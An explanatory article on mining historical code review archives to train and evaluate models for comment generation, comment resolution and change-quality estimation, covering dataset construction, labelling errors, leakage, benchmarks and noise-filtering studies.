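# Learning from Historical Code Review Comments

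## What a code review exchange records

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change to a piece of software before the change joins the shared code. The practice grew out of code inspection, a formal procedure that Fagan described in 1976, in which the author and reviewers went through the code in a meeting. Today most teams review code remotely and in writing, using a dedicated tool that saves their comments. The resulting archives are large. For *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) collected about 13 million comments that Google's programmers had left between September 2014 and July 2016.

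Researchers and companies train machine-learning models on archives of code review comments to make the edits reviewers ask for (comment resolution), write review comments (comment generation), or score code. Each use treats an old exchange between two colleagues as evidence about code, and the quality of that evidence depends on what the two were doing when they wrote the comments.

### How a review proceeds

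The author submits a set of code changes for review. The code-hosting site GitHub calls this set a pull request; Google calls it a "changelist", Facebook a "diff", and most open-source projects a "patch", according to *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022). One or more reviewers then open a comparison of the old and new files. The review tool divides the comparison into diff hunks, which are blocks of added and removed lines with a few unchanged lines around them.

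A reviewer who wants something changed selects the relevant lines and writes a review comment. Google's tool ties each comment to a range of lines and columns in one saved version of one file, as *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) explains. The author uploads an edited version, replies in the comment's thread, or does both. The reviewer looks again and may add more comments. This repeats until the reviewer accepts the change and it merges into the main code, or the people involved abandon it.

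Most reviews are short. Sadowski and colleagues found that over 80% of changes at Google go through at most one round of resolving comments, and that the majority draw no comment beyond the permission to merge. Bosu, Greiler and Bird report in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* that it is not unusual for a change at Microsoft to go through two, three or four versions.

Tools differ in how reviewers give an overall verdict on a change. GitHub's documentation page *Pull request reviews* lists three options: comment, approve or request changes. In Gerrit, a review tool common in open-source projects, a score of +2 means the change can be merged and −2 means it needs major revision. Google's reviewers mark a change "LGTM", for "looks good to me".

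### An invented exchange

The following example is invented. An author submits a short function in the Python language that takes a list of customer scores and returns their average:

```python
def average_score(scores):
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

The reviewer selects the second line and comments: "This fails if the list is empty. Can we return None instead?" (None is Python's value for "nothing here".) The author uploads a new version:

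```python
def average_score(scores):
    if not scores:
        return None
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

Under the comment the author writes "Done." and closes the thread. The reviewer approves, and the change merges.

Someone who mines this exchange for training data can take five signals from it:

- the place where the reviewer saw a problem (the second line)
- the request, in the reviewer's words
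- the edit that followed (two added lines)
- the way the thread ended ("Done.", then closed)
- the fate of the whole change (merged)

The request and the edit together make a comment-edit pair, the basic unit of most of the training data in this field. The five signals suggest, but don't prove, that the first version was bad, the second is good, and the comment explains the difference. If another part of the program adds the result to a number, returning None has only moved the crash there, and perhaps neither person checked.

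### The comment and its place

A comment on a line of code is fair evidence that somebody stopped there, but lines without comments are harder to interpret. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2022) needed examples of good and bad code to train CodeReviewer, a model built on public GitHub reviews. They labelled every change that had drawn a comment as suspicious and the rest as correct. There were two to three times as many uncommented changes, so they randomly discarded some to balance the two groups.

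Code can go without comments for reasons unrelated to its quality. Review tools typically list changed files alphabetically, and a file's position in the list correlates with the number of comments it receives. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) cites this finding by Fregnan and colleagues and names flagging attention as a likely cause. The author matters too. Google developers in their first year typically receive more than twice as many comments per change as others do. Sadowski and colleagues suspect that reviewers have fewer questions as familiarity grows. Newcomers may also write worse code, and comment counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

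Another difficulty is that many comments report no fault. Bosu and colleagues showed seven Microsoft developers 145 comments on the developers' own recent changes and asked them to rate how useful each one was. The developers rated almost 69% as useful or somewhat useful. The rest were mostly false alarms, questions from reviewers trying to understand the code, praise, and remarks about work to be done later. The researchers then built a classifier from these ratings and another 844 comments they had labelled by hand. It classed 65.5% of about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects as useful.

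In that figure, "useful" means that the comment helped the author, and the researchers deliberately counted small points about indentation, naming and typing errors. Far fewer comments are about whether the code works. In the Google survey, only two of 44 developers said that the comments on a change they had recently put through review had found a bug.

How useful a comment is also depends on who wrote it. At Microsoft, 65–71% of comments were useful when the reviewer had reviewed the same file before, compared with 32–37% when the reviewer was new to the file. A dataset that keeps only the comment and the code omits the reviewer's history with the file.

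### The edit

An edit after a comment looks like stronger evidence because somebody did some work. To find such edits, Li and colleagues searched each pull request for a later saved version that changed the commented lines again, and they assumed that the comment had prompted the change.

Bosu and colleagues tested a similar assumption. Their method classed a comment as useful if a later version contained an edit at most one line away from the commented lines. Of the comments it picked out, 88% were useful (its precision), and it picked out 78% of all the useful comments (its recall). The team tried distances of up to ten lines, and one line worked best. A wide window catches edits unrelated to the comment, while a narrow one misses fixes made a few lines further down.

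Edits unrelated to any comment are common enough to matter. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) classified more than 1,400 edits by hand in two projects: ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules. Between 10% and 22% of the edits made during review did not respond to a written comment. ConQAT's developers said almost all of these were the code author's own ideas. Such edits appeared only in tasks where at least one comment had also led to an edit, so they are mixed in with the responses to comments that a data miner is looking for.

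A comment that leads to no edit is also ambiguous. ConQAT developers acted on more than 90% of comments, while GROMACS developers acted on only 65%. In GROMACS, the author and reviewer agreed to drop the remaining comments, so in many of those cases the reviewer presumably accepted the author's view. An author who wants to finish the review may also make an edit they think is pointless, and the files will look the same as if they had agreed with the reviewer.

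### The closed thread and the merge

A resolved thread often means only that the change's author marked it resolved. *Critique*, a chapter by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs on Google's review tool of that name, describes two buttons for the author. "Done" means that the author has dealt with the comment, and "Ack" means that the author has read it. Either one resolves the thread. A reviewer may also approve the change while comments are still open and never check whether the author dealt with them. The chapter presents this as a deliberate show of trust, which saves time when the author and reviewer work in distant time zones. GitHub's *About pull request reviews* says that the person who opened a pull request can likewise mark its conversations as resolved.

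Microsoft's tool, CodeFlow, had five labels for a thread, including "Resolved" and "Won't Fix". Anyone in the review could set them, and each team decided what they meant. Still, 92% of the comments marked "Won't Fix" were not useful, while about 80% of those marked "Resolved" or "Closed" were. Authors sometimes marked a good comment "Won't Fix" because they meant to return to it later. Surprisingly, Bosu and colleagues found that 88% of comments were useful when the author didn't reply in the thread, compared with 49% when the author did. Authors who didn't reply had very often just made the change. In the invented exchange, the word "Done." therefore adds little, and a missing reply would not have been a bad sign.

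The merge is the coarsest of the five signals. It gives every hunk in the pull request the same label, whether the reviewer studied it or scrolled past it. Developers at Google can merge a change in an emergency and have a colleague review it afterwards, and they can roll back a merged change that turns out badly. CodeFlow let authors merge without any approval. Acceptance also depends on circumstances outside the code. Sadowski and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects by Kononenko and colleagues that linked acceptance to social factors such as the reviewer's workload and the author's experience.

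Abandonment may not always reflect a judgment about a change's quality. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) says that a change in Gerrit counts as abandoned when reviewers judge it too poor or in need of too much rework. It also notes that reviewers can decide not to respond to an invitation, so a change may stall before anyone has found fault with it.

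### Mined history and live feedback

There are many doubts about each signal, so the main appeal of old reviews is that programmers have already written them in the course of their work. *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) reports that programmers at Google write millions of comments a year. Old reviews also show what happened after each comment. The classifier at Microsoft relied on later edits and the final status of the thread, neither of which exists yet when a reviewer writes a comment.

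The drawback of historical reviews is that the people involved are no longer available to explain them. When Beller and colleagues could not tell what an edit to ConQAT was for, they asked its developers, and they dropped the task from the study if the developers could not explain it either. They had no such contact with the GROMACS team, so they dropped that project's unclear tasks without asking. Researchers cannot ask developers about each unclear edit when they are studying hundreds of thousands of threads from strangers' projects.

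A worse gap for training a model is that old reviews contain verdicts only on code that people wrote at the time. Suppose a model responds to the invented comment by making the function stop with a clear error message when the list is empty. The reviewer might well have preferred that to None but never saw it, and comparing it with the stored edit can show only that the two differ.

Live feedback fills this gap. Google put a model for resolving comments into its review tool, where the author of a change can preview the model's edit, apply it, and rate it helpful or not helpful. The tool logs previews and applied edits. During the trial period, the team used the "not helpful" ratings to find recurring mistakes and then wrote rules to filter them out. Collecting this feedback requires a working product and willing users, and Frömmgen and Kharatyan warn that wrong suggestions waste developers'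 time and erode their trust. The feedback also covers only the suggestions the system showed. Applying an edit means roughly the same as replying "Done.", that the author judged the change good enough to move on.

### Training methods and measures

Two ways of training on reviews recur in this field. One is supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a model that already has general training. It uses pairs of inputs and desired outputs to make the model more likely to produce outputs of that kind. For the invented exchange, the input would be the first version of the function with the comment, and the desired output would be the second version. The model learns to imitate the author's revision, including any mistakes in it.

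A reward model takes code as input and returns a score, so it can score code that no reviewer ever saw. Developers use the scores to choose among another model's outputs, or to train that model to produce outputs that score higher. If the reward model's training labels come from merges or missing comments, its scores are based on the weakest of the signals.

Researchers often measure comment resolution by exact match, the share of cases in which the model's edit is identical to the human's. A model that wrote `if len(scores) == 0:` in place of `if not scores:` would have failed by this measure, even though the function would behave the same for every list. The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Heumüller and Ortmeier trace the measure to a 2019 study by Tufano and colleagues, whose model reached 16% with one attempt per case and 36% with ten.

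Researchers usually score written comments with BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation. It scores a text by how many of its words and short word sequences also occur in a reference text, with a penalty for texts that are too short. "What happens with no entries?" makes nearly the same point as the invented reviewer's first sentence but would score close to zero because the two share no words. "This fails if the list is long. Can we return None instead?" would score very well even though it is false.

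Comparing results across papers is even harder. Heumüller and Ortmeier surveyed 24 studies and counted 48 different combinations of task and measure, 22 of which appeared in only one paper.

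## How review threads become training examples

A model learns from separate examples, each with an input and a desired output. A review archive holds threads, file versions and dates, so researchers have to write rules for matching comments to code. Heumüller and Ortmeier found only three datasets that different researchers had reused, and the rules behind those three have shaped much of the published work. One research group released two of the datasets, in 2021 and 2022, and Li and colleagues built the third for CodeReviewer.

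### One method, one comment

In *Towards Automating Code Review Activities*, Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) collected triplets from reviews of Java code in 6,388 projects on Gerrit and 2,566 on GitHub. Each triplet held a method (a function that belongs to a class) as submitted, a reviewer's comment on it, and the method as resubmitted. After discarding remarks such as "thank you", the team kept a method only if it had received a single comment in that round of review, so the next version was probably a response to that comment.

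To make learning easier, they replaced most names in the code with numbered placeholders and kept only methods of up to 100 tokens (words, numbers or symbols). The placeholders couldn't represent a name that first appeared in the revised version, so they discarded every fix that introduced one. In the invented exchange, the pair would have been unusable if the author had answered the reviewer by calling a new helper function, `safe_average`.

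That left 17,194 triplets. The model reproduced the human's edit in 12% of cases with one attempt and 31% with ten. A second model, which was not given the comment, did so in 3% and 16%. The comment therefore quadrupled the success rate on a single attempt, which is reasonable early evidence that comments contain information about the edit that is missing from the code.

A year later, in *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation*, Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues (2022) dropped the placeholders and allowed much longer methods. They filtered 382,955 triplets down to 167,799, of which 63% introduced new names or values. The biggest cut removed 86,604 triplets with more than one comment, about a third of those left at that stage. They used only accepted pull requests so the model would learn changes that led to approved code. Heumüller and Ortmeier report that, on this harder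 data, the new model matched the human's edit with one attempt in 14% of cases when given the comment and 5% without it.

### Collecting the CodeReviewer data

Li and colleagues expanded from one language to nine: C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby. For each language, they took the 10,000 GitHub projects with the most stars, which users give to projects they like. They removed projects whose licences didn't allow the data to be redistributed, then those with fewer than 1,500 pull requests. The last step also removed copies of other projects, because a copy on GitHub doesn't inherit the original's pull requests. The remaining projects are large, busy, popular and open-source, and include no company's private code.

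Li and colleagues collected the reviews with ETCR, a mining tool that Heumüller and colleagues published in 2021. Given a project's name and an access key, ETCR downloads pull requests, commits (saved sets of edits), comments and source files through GitHub's programming interface and stores them in a database. After using the tool to find each comment's commit and file, Li and colleagues queried GitHub again for the old and new versions of the file and the comparison between them.

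The 1,161 projects that supplied the pre-training data had about 7.9 million pull requests. These yielded 2.5 million changes with comments and 4.3 million without, but the balance varied widely by language. In the C projects, uncommented changes outnumbered commented ones by more than two to one, while in the Ruby projects commented changes were more numerous (126,000 against 90,000). Differences in how readily each project's reviewers comment seem a likelier explanation than differences in code quality.

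Li and colleagues describe a round of review with four symbols. C0 is the code before the change, C1 is the code that the author submits, R is the reviewer's comment, and C2 is the version that follows. In the invented exchange, C0 is the file before `average_score` existed, C1 contains the two-line function, R is the request to return None, and C2 has the extra two lines. From these parts they made examples for three tasks:

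| Task | Input | Desired output | Source of the label | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change quality estimation | Diff hunk from C0 to C1 | Faulty or correct | Faulty if anyone commented on the hunk, otherwise correct | About 266,000 |
| Comment generation | Diff hunk from C0 to C1 | R | The earliest comment on the hunk, leaving out the author's own | About 118,000 |
| Comment resolution | Lines from C1, and R | Matching lines from C2 | A later commit that changes the commented lines again | About 150,000 |

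The training examples use diff hunks because whole files were too long for the model and often contained several unrelated comments. However, a hunk gives the model only a few lines of code. For example, whether `average_score` will ever receive an empty list depends on the code that calls it, which may be in another file.

### Where the labelling rules fail

The rule for change quality labels code correctly if reviewers comment on all faulty code and only on faulty code. The code in the invented exchange did have a fault, so its label is right. If the reviewer had run out of time before reaching that file, the same two lines would have entered the dataset as an example of correct code.

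Comment generation has a different weakness because its examples keep only one comment per change. If a second reviewer had looked at the function an hour earlier and written "Could we call this mean_score?", that remark would have become the desired output, and the comment about the crash would have been dropped. A model that spotted the crash would then score close to zero on this example. Li and colleagues acknowledge that several reviewers may see a change from different angles and that keeping one comment per change biases the data.

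The rule for comment resolution fails when the author edits the commented lines for another reason. Suppose the author never dealt with the empty list, but two days later renamed `scores` to `ratings` throughout the file:

```python
def average_score(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

The commented line has changed, so the rule pairs "Can we return None instead?" with a renaming. Such mistakes are probably not rare, since Beller and colleagues found many edits that answered no written comment. The rule can also miss a real answer. If the author left the function alone and made the calling code check for an empty list, the reviewer might be satisfied, but the commented lines would not change, so the rule would produce no comment-edit pair.

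Li and colleagues also extracted the code in a way that makes the task a little easier than the real one. They took the lines of C1 and C2 from the diff between those two versions, so the model receives the lines around the human's edit. In a live review that diff doesn't exist yet, so a tool has to pick the lines using only the comment and its position.

They dropped every case in which several comments led to one edit, or one comment led to several edits. Suppose the author in the invented exchange had received both comments and answered them in a single upload:

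```python
def mean_score(scores):
    if not scores:
        return None
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

Pairing this edit with each comment would make two examples, each containing a change that its comment didn't request. A model trained on them could learn to rename functions when someone reports a crash. To split the edit correctly, someone would have to judge which line answers which comment. When several edits follow one comment, it is also unclear whether the first was a failed attempt, part of the answer, or something else.

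Dropping these cases makes the dataset cleaner, but it removes the code that people argued about most. The remaining pairs tend to involve small requests that the author settled in one attempt. A similar rule in Tufano and colleagues' 2022 dataset removed a third of the triplets it was applied to.

### Splits and leakage

Researchers train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on another. In review data the two parts can easily overlap, a problem known as leakage. The revised code from one round of review is the submitted code of the next, and two comments on the same change share the same lines. If a random split puts one of two related examples in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can score well by remembering code it saw in training.

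Li and colleagues therefore split their data by project. They used projects with more than 2,500 pull requests for pre-training and training, and those with 1,500 to 2,500 for validation and testing, so no project appears in both groups. This also means the model is always tested on projects with fewer pull requests than those it learned from.

The choice of split can change a score a lot. Heumüller and Ortmeier describe RevCom, a 2023 system by Shuvo and colleagues that finds old changes similar to a new one and suggests the comments those changes received. Its BLEU score was 14.8 (out of 100) when it searched the same project's history and 8.3 when it searched other projects. The higher score can be a fair measure for a team that trains a tool on its own archive and will use it on its own code, provided the test reviews are more recent than the ones in the archive.

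Heumüller and Ortmeier recommend testing a model only on changes that are newer than everything in its training set, to avoid what they call temporal bias. Versions of the same code share a history, so a model that has seen later versions has an unfair advantage on earlier ones. Few of the 24 studies in their survey discuss the problem, although Hellendoorn and colleagues split their 2021 dataset by both date and project. Splitting by project alone keeps most related versions together, but a model can still learn a convention from 2021 and apply it to a review from 2016.

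Heumüller and Ortmeier also noticed that CodeReviewer's exact match rate for comment resolution rose by only about two percentage points between one attempt and ten, whereas the rate for the 2021 model by Tufano and colleagues rose from 12% to 31%. They suggest overfitting or leakage as possible reasons and want to see the model tested on other data. A simpler explanation is that its ten attempts were nearly identical.

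Today's large language models pose a further risk that no split made in 2022 can remove. Their training data contains huge amounts of public code, probably including the merged versions of many of these projects.

### The original scores

Li and colleagues report that CodeReviewer matched the human's edit in 30.3% of the comment resolution cases, compared with 24.4% for CodeT5, a general code model they fine-tuned on the same examples. They also tested copying the submitted code unchanged. The copy never matched the revised version but still got a BLEU score of 58.8, which shows that BLEU is a poor measure of whether an edit is right.

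The model's comments scored only 5.3 on BLEU. Six professional programmers also rated its comments on 100 changes that the researchers had picked for their quality. On scales from 1 to 5, the comments averaged 3.6 for informativeness and 3.2 for relevance. Both averages were higher than those of the other models tested, but the sample left out the messier changes that a tool would encounter in practice.

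CodeReviewer predicted change quality with 73.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. To interpret this figure, Heumüller and Ortmeier trained two simple classifiers on the same data, using just six features, such as the length of the change, the number of added lines and the share of "if" statements. The better classifier took 37 seconds to train and test on a laptop and reached 69.8% accuracy, higher than every model in the original comparison except CodeReviewer. Much of what the larger models learned from these labels may have been that long and complicated changes draw more comments.

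The scores also depend on the test set having equal numbers of commented and uncommented hunks. Reviewers had commented on 78.6% of the hunks that CodeReviewer flagged as faulty. With the same error rates, that figure would fall to between 55% and 65% at the natural ratio of two or three uncommented changes to every commented one. Hellendoorn and colleagues left their data unbalanced, with comments on only 10% of the code fragments, and none of their models got above 50%.

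Li and colleagues released the examples for all three tasks, though the public archive doesn't include the much larger pre-training set. Researchers have since used these examples heavily. Scores on comment resolution have risen, but not dramatically. *Intention is All You Need* (2025) reports that the best technique reaches 40% accuracy on a popular benchmark for the task. The paper proposes having a model first rewrite the comment as an explicit instruction, such as "change a to b", and then carry it out.

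### Adding the rest of the project

Most of the newer work tests models that write reviews. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 99 papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that reviewing tasks, such as writing comments, account for nearly 60% of the datasets from the era of large language models. These datasets also cover more languages. Of the earlier datasets, 59% covered only one language, while 34% of the recent ones cover nine or more.

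The common complaint about CodeReviewer's data is that it lacks context. *AACR-Bench* (2026) calls it the most widely used dataset of its kind but objects that it contains only fragments of a diff, whereas a human reviewer can open any file in the project. ContextCRBench, a 2025 dataset covering nine languages and 90 projects, adds the surrounding file, but that still isn't enough to find a fault that involves two files. *AACR-Bench* covers several languages and gives the model the whole project.

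Two benchmarks from September 2025 changed the unit from the hunk to the pull request. *SWR-Bench* (2025) supplies the complete pull request with a snapshot of the project at the time. For *CodeFuse-CR-Bench*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) assembled 601 examples from 70 Python projects, each with the pull request, the state of the project and the issue (the bug report or feature request) behind the change. They check the location and form of a model's comments with fixed rules and use another model to judge their quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored best overall among the models tested, but no model was best at everything, and some handled added irrelevant context worse than others.

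When the input is a whole pull request, the desired output is everything the reviewers wrote about the change, so there is no need to arbitrarily choose the earliest comment. The model also has to choose where to comment. The comment generation examples in CodeReviewer's data don't require this because they include only hunks that drew a comment.

*Sphinx* (2026) departs further from the archive, on the premise that human comments are often only loosely tied to the code. It pairs comments with versions of the code that contain plausible mistakes. For the invented exchange, this could mean taking the merged function, deleting the check for an empty list, and attaching a comment that points out the missing check. The link between fault and comment is then certain, because the same process produced both. But a model trained this way learns about mistakes that somebody thought to create, and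 real authors may make others.

### Turning comments into tests

All of these datasets still need some way to decide whether a model's comment makes the same point as the human's. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, replace the comparison of texts with a test, a short program that checks other code. For the invented exchange it could be:

```python
def test_empty_list():
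    assert average_score([]) is None
```

The test fails on the first version of the function and passes on the second. A version with `if len(scores) == 0:` would pass too, although exact match would count it as wrong.

The c-CRAB benchmark starts with 1,313 review comments on 671 pull requests from Guo and colleagues' data. A language model selected 595 comments that raised a specific, checkable problem. The researchers then built a working copy of each project, and the model had up to three attempts per comment to write a test that failed before the human's fix and passed after it. This worked for 481 comments. Finally, the researchers gave each of these comments to a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs programs itself) without showing it the test. They kept the 234 comments, on 184 pull requests, for which the agent's edit passed the test.

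To score a reviewing tool, researchers have it review the pull request, pass its comments to the same coding agent, and run the tests on the code the agent produces. In one case, the tool Codex described the same crash as the human reviewer in completely different words. Its comment had a BLEU score of zero, but the agent fixed the problem and the test passed.

Most of the tests are less flexible than the one above. Only 42 run the code and check how it behaves. The other 192, or 82%, are structural, meaning they inspect the source code, for instance for a particular name. One reviewer had asked for a database field limited to 200 characters to become a text field without a limit. Claude Code noticed the limit and proposed a higher one, but it failed because the test checked for the name of the unlimited field. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success for their method, which is reasonable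 because a higher limit only postpones the problem. But a structural test would also reject a good solution that the reviewer hadn't thought of. Even the behavioural test for `average_score` would fail a version that stopped with a clear error message.

| Tool | Comments written | Behavioural tests passed | Structural tests passed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
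| Devin Review | 1,344 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Together the four tools passed 41.5% of the tests. The human comments scored 100% only because the researchers had removed every comment the coding agent couldn't act on successfully. The results date from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

The ranking partly reflects how much each tool writes, since c-CRAB has no penalty for extra comments. Claude Code passed 75 tests with 1,336 comments and Codex passed 47 with 324, so Codex passed more than twice as many tests per comment. A tool can also write useful comments and still score low. Two annotators read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 77 useful. The sample is small, but it suggests that the tools mostly raised valid points that the human reviewers hadn't made, which don't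 count toward the c-CRAB score.

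## Noisy comments and what cleaning them achieves

Li and colleagues cleaned the CodeReviewer data twice before releasing it. They first filtered comments by length and keywords, then removed more with a small classifier trained on comments they had labelled by hand. Three other teams have since read samples of the remaining comments, and each judged about a third or more of its sample unsuitable for teaching a model to write reviews.

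### Three audits

In *Code Review Automation*, Tufano, Dabić and colleagues (2024) studied how well review models handle different kinds of request. They read 2,291 test cases from three systems: CodeReviewer; the 2022 model by Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues; and CommentFinder, which finds similar old code and reuses its comment. They discarded 574 cases (25%) as faulty data. In 281 of these, a person couldn't work out what the comment meant from the model's input. In another 182, the comment asked for no change, as in "Awesome work so far, Eli!"

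The share of faulty cases ranged from 16% to 32%, depending on the system and the task. It was highest for comment generation in the CodeReviewer data, where the team discarded 132 of 412 cases.

The audit also counted a fault in comment-edit pairs that is hard to detect automatically. In 49 of the 514 CodeReviewer cases for comment resolution, or almost 10%, the author changed the code after the comment but didn't do what it asked, as in the invented pair that matches "Can we return None instead?" with a renaming. When such a case is used for testing, a model that correctly carries out the request is marked wrong. When it is used for training, it makes the model less likely to give the right answer.

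Two later audits covered only comment generation and randomly sampled CodeReviewer's training examples. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Too Noisy To Learn*, labelled 98 of 270 comments noisy. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, classed 184 of 383 pairs as misaligned, meaning a model can't learn the link between the change and the comment from the input it receives.

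| Audit | Sample for comment generation | Reason to reject a comment | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | 412 test cases, Java only, chosen partly by how well the model had done | A person can't tell what it refers to from the model's input, or it asks for no change | 132 (32%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 270 random training examples | It requests no direct, applicable action, or it is unclear | 98 (36%) |
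| Centellas-Claros and colleagues | 383 random training examples | It isn't actionable feedback that a model could be expected to write from the diff alone | 184 (48%) |

(Centellas-Claros and colleagues quote the two earlier rates as 38% and 25%, which doesn't match the CodeReviewer figures in those papers.)

The gap between 32% and 36% is small enough to be chance. The jump to 48% has more to do with the definition. Suppose a reviewer recommends a helper function from another file. Liu and colleagues would call the comment valid if the request is clear. Centellas-Claros and colleagues would call it misaligned, because a model given only the diff has no information about the helper. They put 61 pairs in this category. Excluding those from the count leaves 123 of 383, or 32%. This matches the older audits only roughly, since Tufano and colleagues also rejected some comments for missing context.

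People also disagree about which comments are noise even when they use the same definition. Two of the researchers on the 2025 audit separately labelled the same 50 comments and agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). Kappa rose to 0.83 after they discussed their differences. One of them then labelled the other 220 comments and consulted colleagues on the doubtful ones. In the 2026 audit, two people labelled all 383 pairs, with a kappa of 0.76.

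### What the misaligned pairs contain

Centellas-Claros and colleagues sorted their 184 misaligned pairs into three groups. They don't quote the comments, so the examples here are from other studies and fit the groups' definitions.

| Group | Pairs | Most common types | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic ambiguity | 25 | Unclear intent (20), reviewer unsure whether there is a problem (5) | "Need some edit here?" |
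| Lack of actionability | 98 | Questions (56), remarks (32) | "Why do we have this flag?" |
| Context dependence | 61 | Impossible to infer from the diff (44), about code elsewhere in the file (14) | "We should use keyService here" |

The ambiguous example comes from *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2025), and the question about the flag comes from Liu and colleagues. Tufano and colleagues quote the comment about `keyService`. The reviewer went on to explain that the service stores keys temporarily so that the program doesn't keep downloading them under heavy load.

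Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that many of these comments are a legitimate part of review and are only unsuitable as training targets. This is convincing for context-dependent comments. The `keyService` comment was useful because the reviewer knew things about the project that the diff doesn't show. It might make a good example for comment resolution, where the model is given the comment, so deleting such a pair from every dataset would waste it. For comment generation, the better remedy is to give the model more of the project, or to let it write nothing when it has too little information, and the 2026 paper recommends both.

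The argument is harder to assess for the 98 comments that request no change. Reviewers have good reasons to ask questions, since review is also how people learn about each other's code, but the Microsoft developers in Bosu and colleagues' study generally didn't find such questions useful. Some questions are also polite requests, and "Why do we have this flag?" may have led the author to delete the flag. Finding out would require seeing what the author did next, but Tufano and colleagues couldn't recover the later code from this part of the CodeReviewer data. The 2026 audit judged only the diff and the comment, so it is unknown how many of the 56 questions led to a fix.

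Even a reasonable question can be a poor example for a tool to imitate. A human reviewer who asks why a flag exists wants to know the answer and may spot a problem in it. If a tool posts the same question because reviewers asked it about similar diffs, the author has to write an explanation that perhaps nobody needs.

The 25 ambiguous comments are harder to defend. If two researchers with code review experience couldn't tell what the reviewer wanted, the code's author may have struggled too, although they could ask the reviewer.

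### Filtering with a language model

Simple rules don't find this kind of noise. When Liu and colleagues applied the rules from the 2021 work by Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues to the CodeReviewer data, the rules flagged no comments. The team then gave three language models, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama and Llama 3, the definitions of valid and noisy comments and had each one sort the 270 comments the team had labelled by hand.

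GPT-3.5 produced the cleanest selection when it saw only the comment, without the diff. Centellas-Claros and colleagues later reran this prompt on the same comments. It kept 89 of the 270, with a precision of 85% and a recall of 44% for valid comments, which implies the following counts:

| | Valid | Noisy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 172 | 98 | 270 |
| Kept | 76 | 13 | 89 |
| Discarded | 96 | 85 | 181 |

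The filter raises the share of valid comments from 64% to 85% and removes most of the noise. But it also discards 96 of the 172 valid comments, and these make up more than half of the comments it removes. In the original run by Liu and colleagues, the same prompt was even stricter and kept 74 comments, with the same precision and a recall of 37%. Llama 3 was much more lenient. It kept 194 comments, 75% of them valid, and discarded only 15% of all valid comments.

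GPT-3.5's precision fell from 85% to 76% when the prompt also included the diff. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer prompts distract the model. On the 383 pairs from the 2026 audit, precision fell from 76% to 58%, only six points above the 52% that comes from keeping everything.

Reading only the comment is a serious weakness in a filter, because it can judge only the phrasing. It can't check whether the comment is true, or whether anyone could have written it from the diff. Phrasing can also be misleading. The models often accepted questions that contained a name from the code, such as why `preexec_fn` wasn't set in an earlier version.

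Centellas-Claros and colleagues added their taxonomy to the prompt, but the explicit categories mostly didn't help. When GPT-3.5 read only the comments, its F1 score for valid comments, which combines precision and recall, fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69 on the 270 comments and from 0.65 to 0.63 on the 383. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.41 to 0.55 on both samples, mainly because the share of valid comments it rejected fell from nearly three-quarters to about 60%. When it also saw the diff, it still rejected around 85% of valid comments.

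Both models were old by July 2026, and a current one might well do better. Near-perfect scores are unlikely, though, because the people who wrote the definitions disagreed about how to apply them.

### Retraining on the comments that remain

A filter that discards half of the valid comments could still be worthwhile if the model learns more from the rest. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran their filters over all 117,739 training examples. GPT-3.5 took 39 hours, cost about $50 and kept 39,625 examples. A person spending a minute on each comment would need about 2,000 hours. Llama 3 kept 87,872 examples. If the precision measured on the sample holds for the whole dataset, the GPT-3.5 filter discarded about 41,000 valid comments.

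They then fine-tuned CodeReviewer on the original data, on each filtered set, and on random samples the same size as each filtered set. The random samples separate the effect of better data from that of less data. The first BLEU column covers the whole test set, and the second covers only the test comments that human annotators had judged valid.

| Training data | Examples | BLEU, all | BLEU, valid only | Informativeness (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) |
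|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 117,739 | 5.73 | 6.17 | 3.44 | 2.48 |
| Filtered by Llama 3 | 87,872 | 5.97 | 6.63 | 4.08 | 2.72 |
| Random, same size | 87,872 | 5.63 | 6.18 | – | – |
| Filtered by GPT-3.5 | 39,625 | 6.04 | 6.97 | 4.27 | 2.77 |
| Random, same size | 39,625 | 5.63 | 6.20 | – | – |

The stricter filter gave the better model with less than half as many examples. Removing two-thirds of the data at random lowered BLEU by only 0.1, so the model had far more examples than it needed, and losing 41,000 valid comments did little harm. A team that trains on a few thousand comments from its own archive might not get the same result.

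Filtering gave a small overall BLEU gain of about 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues had already gained 0.4 over the published CodeReviewer score by changing the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update. The 13% gain on valid test comments is more impressive, particularly as the score on noisy ones fell from 5.41 to 5.02, which would be expected if the model had stopped imitating noise.

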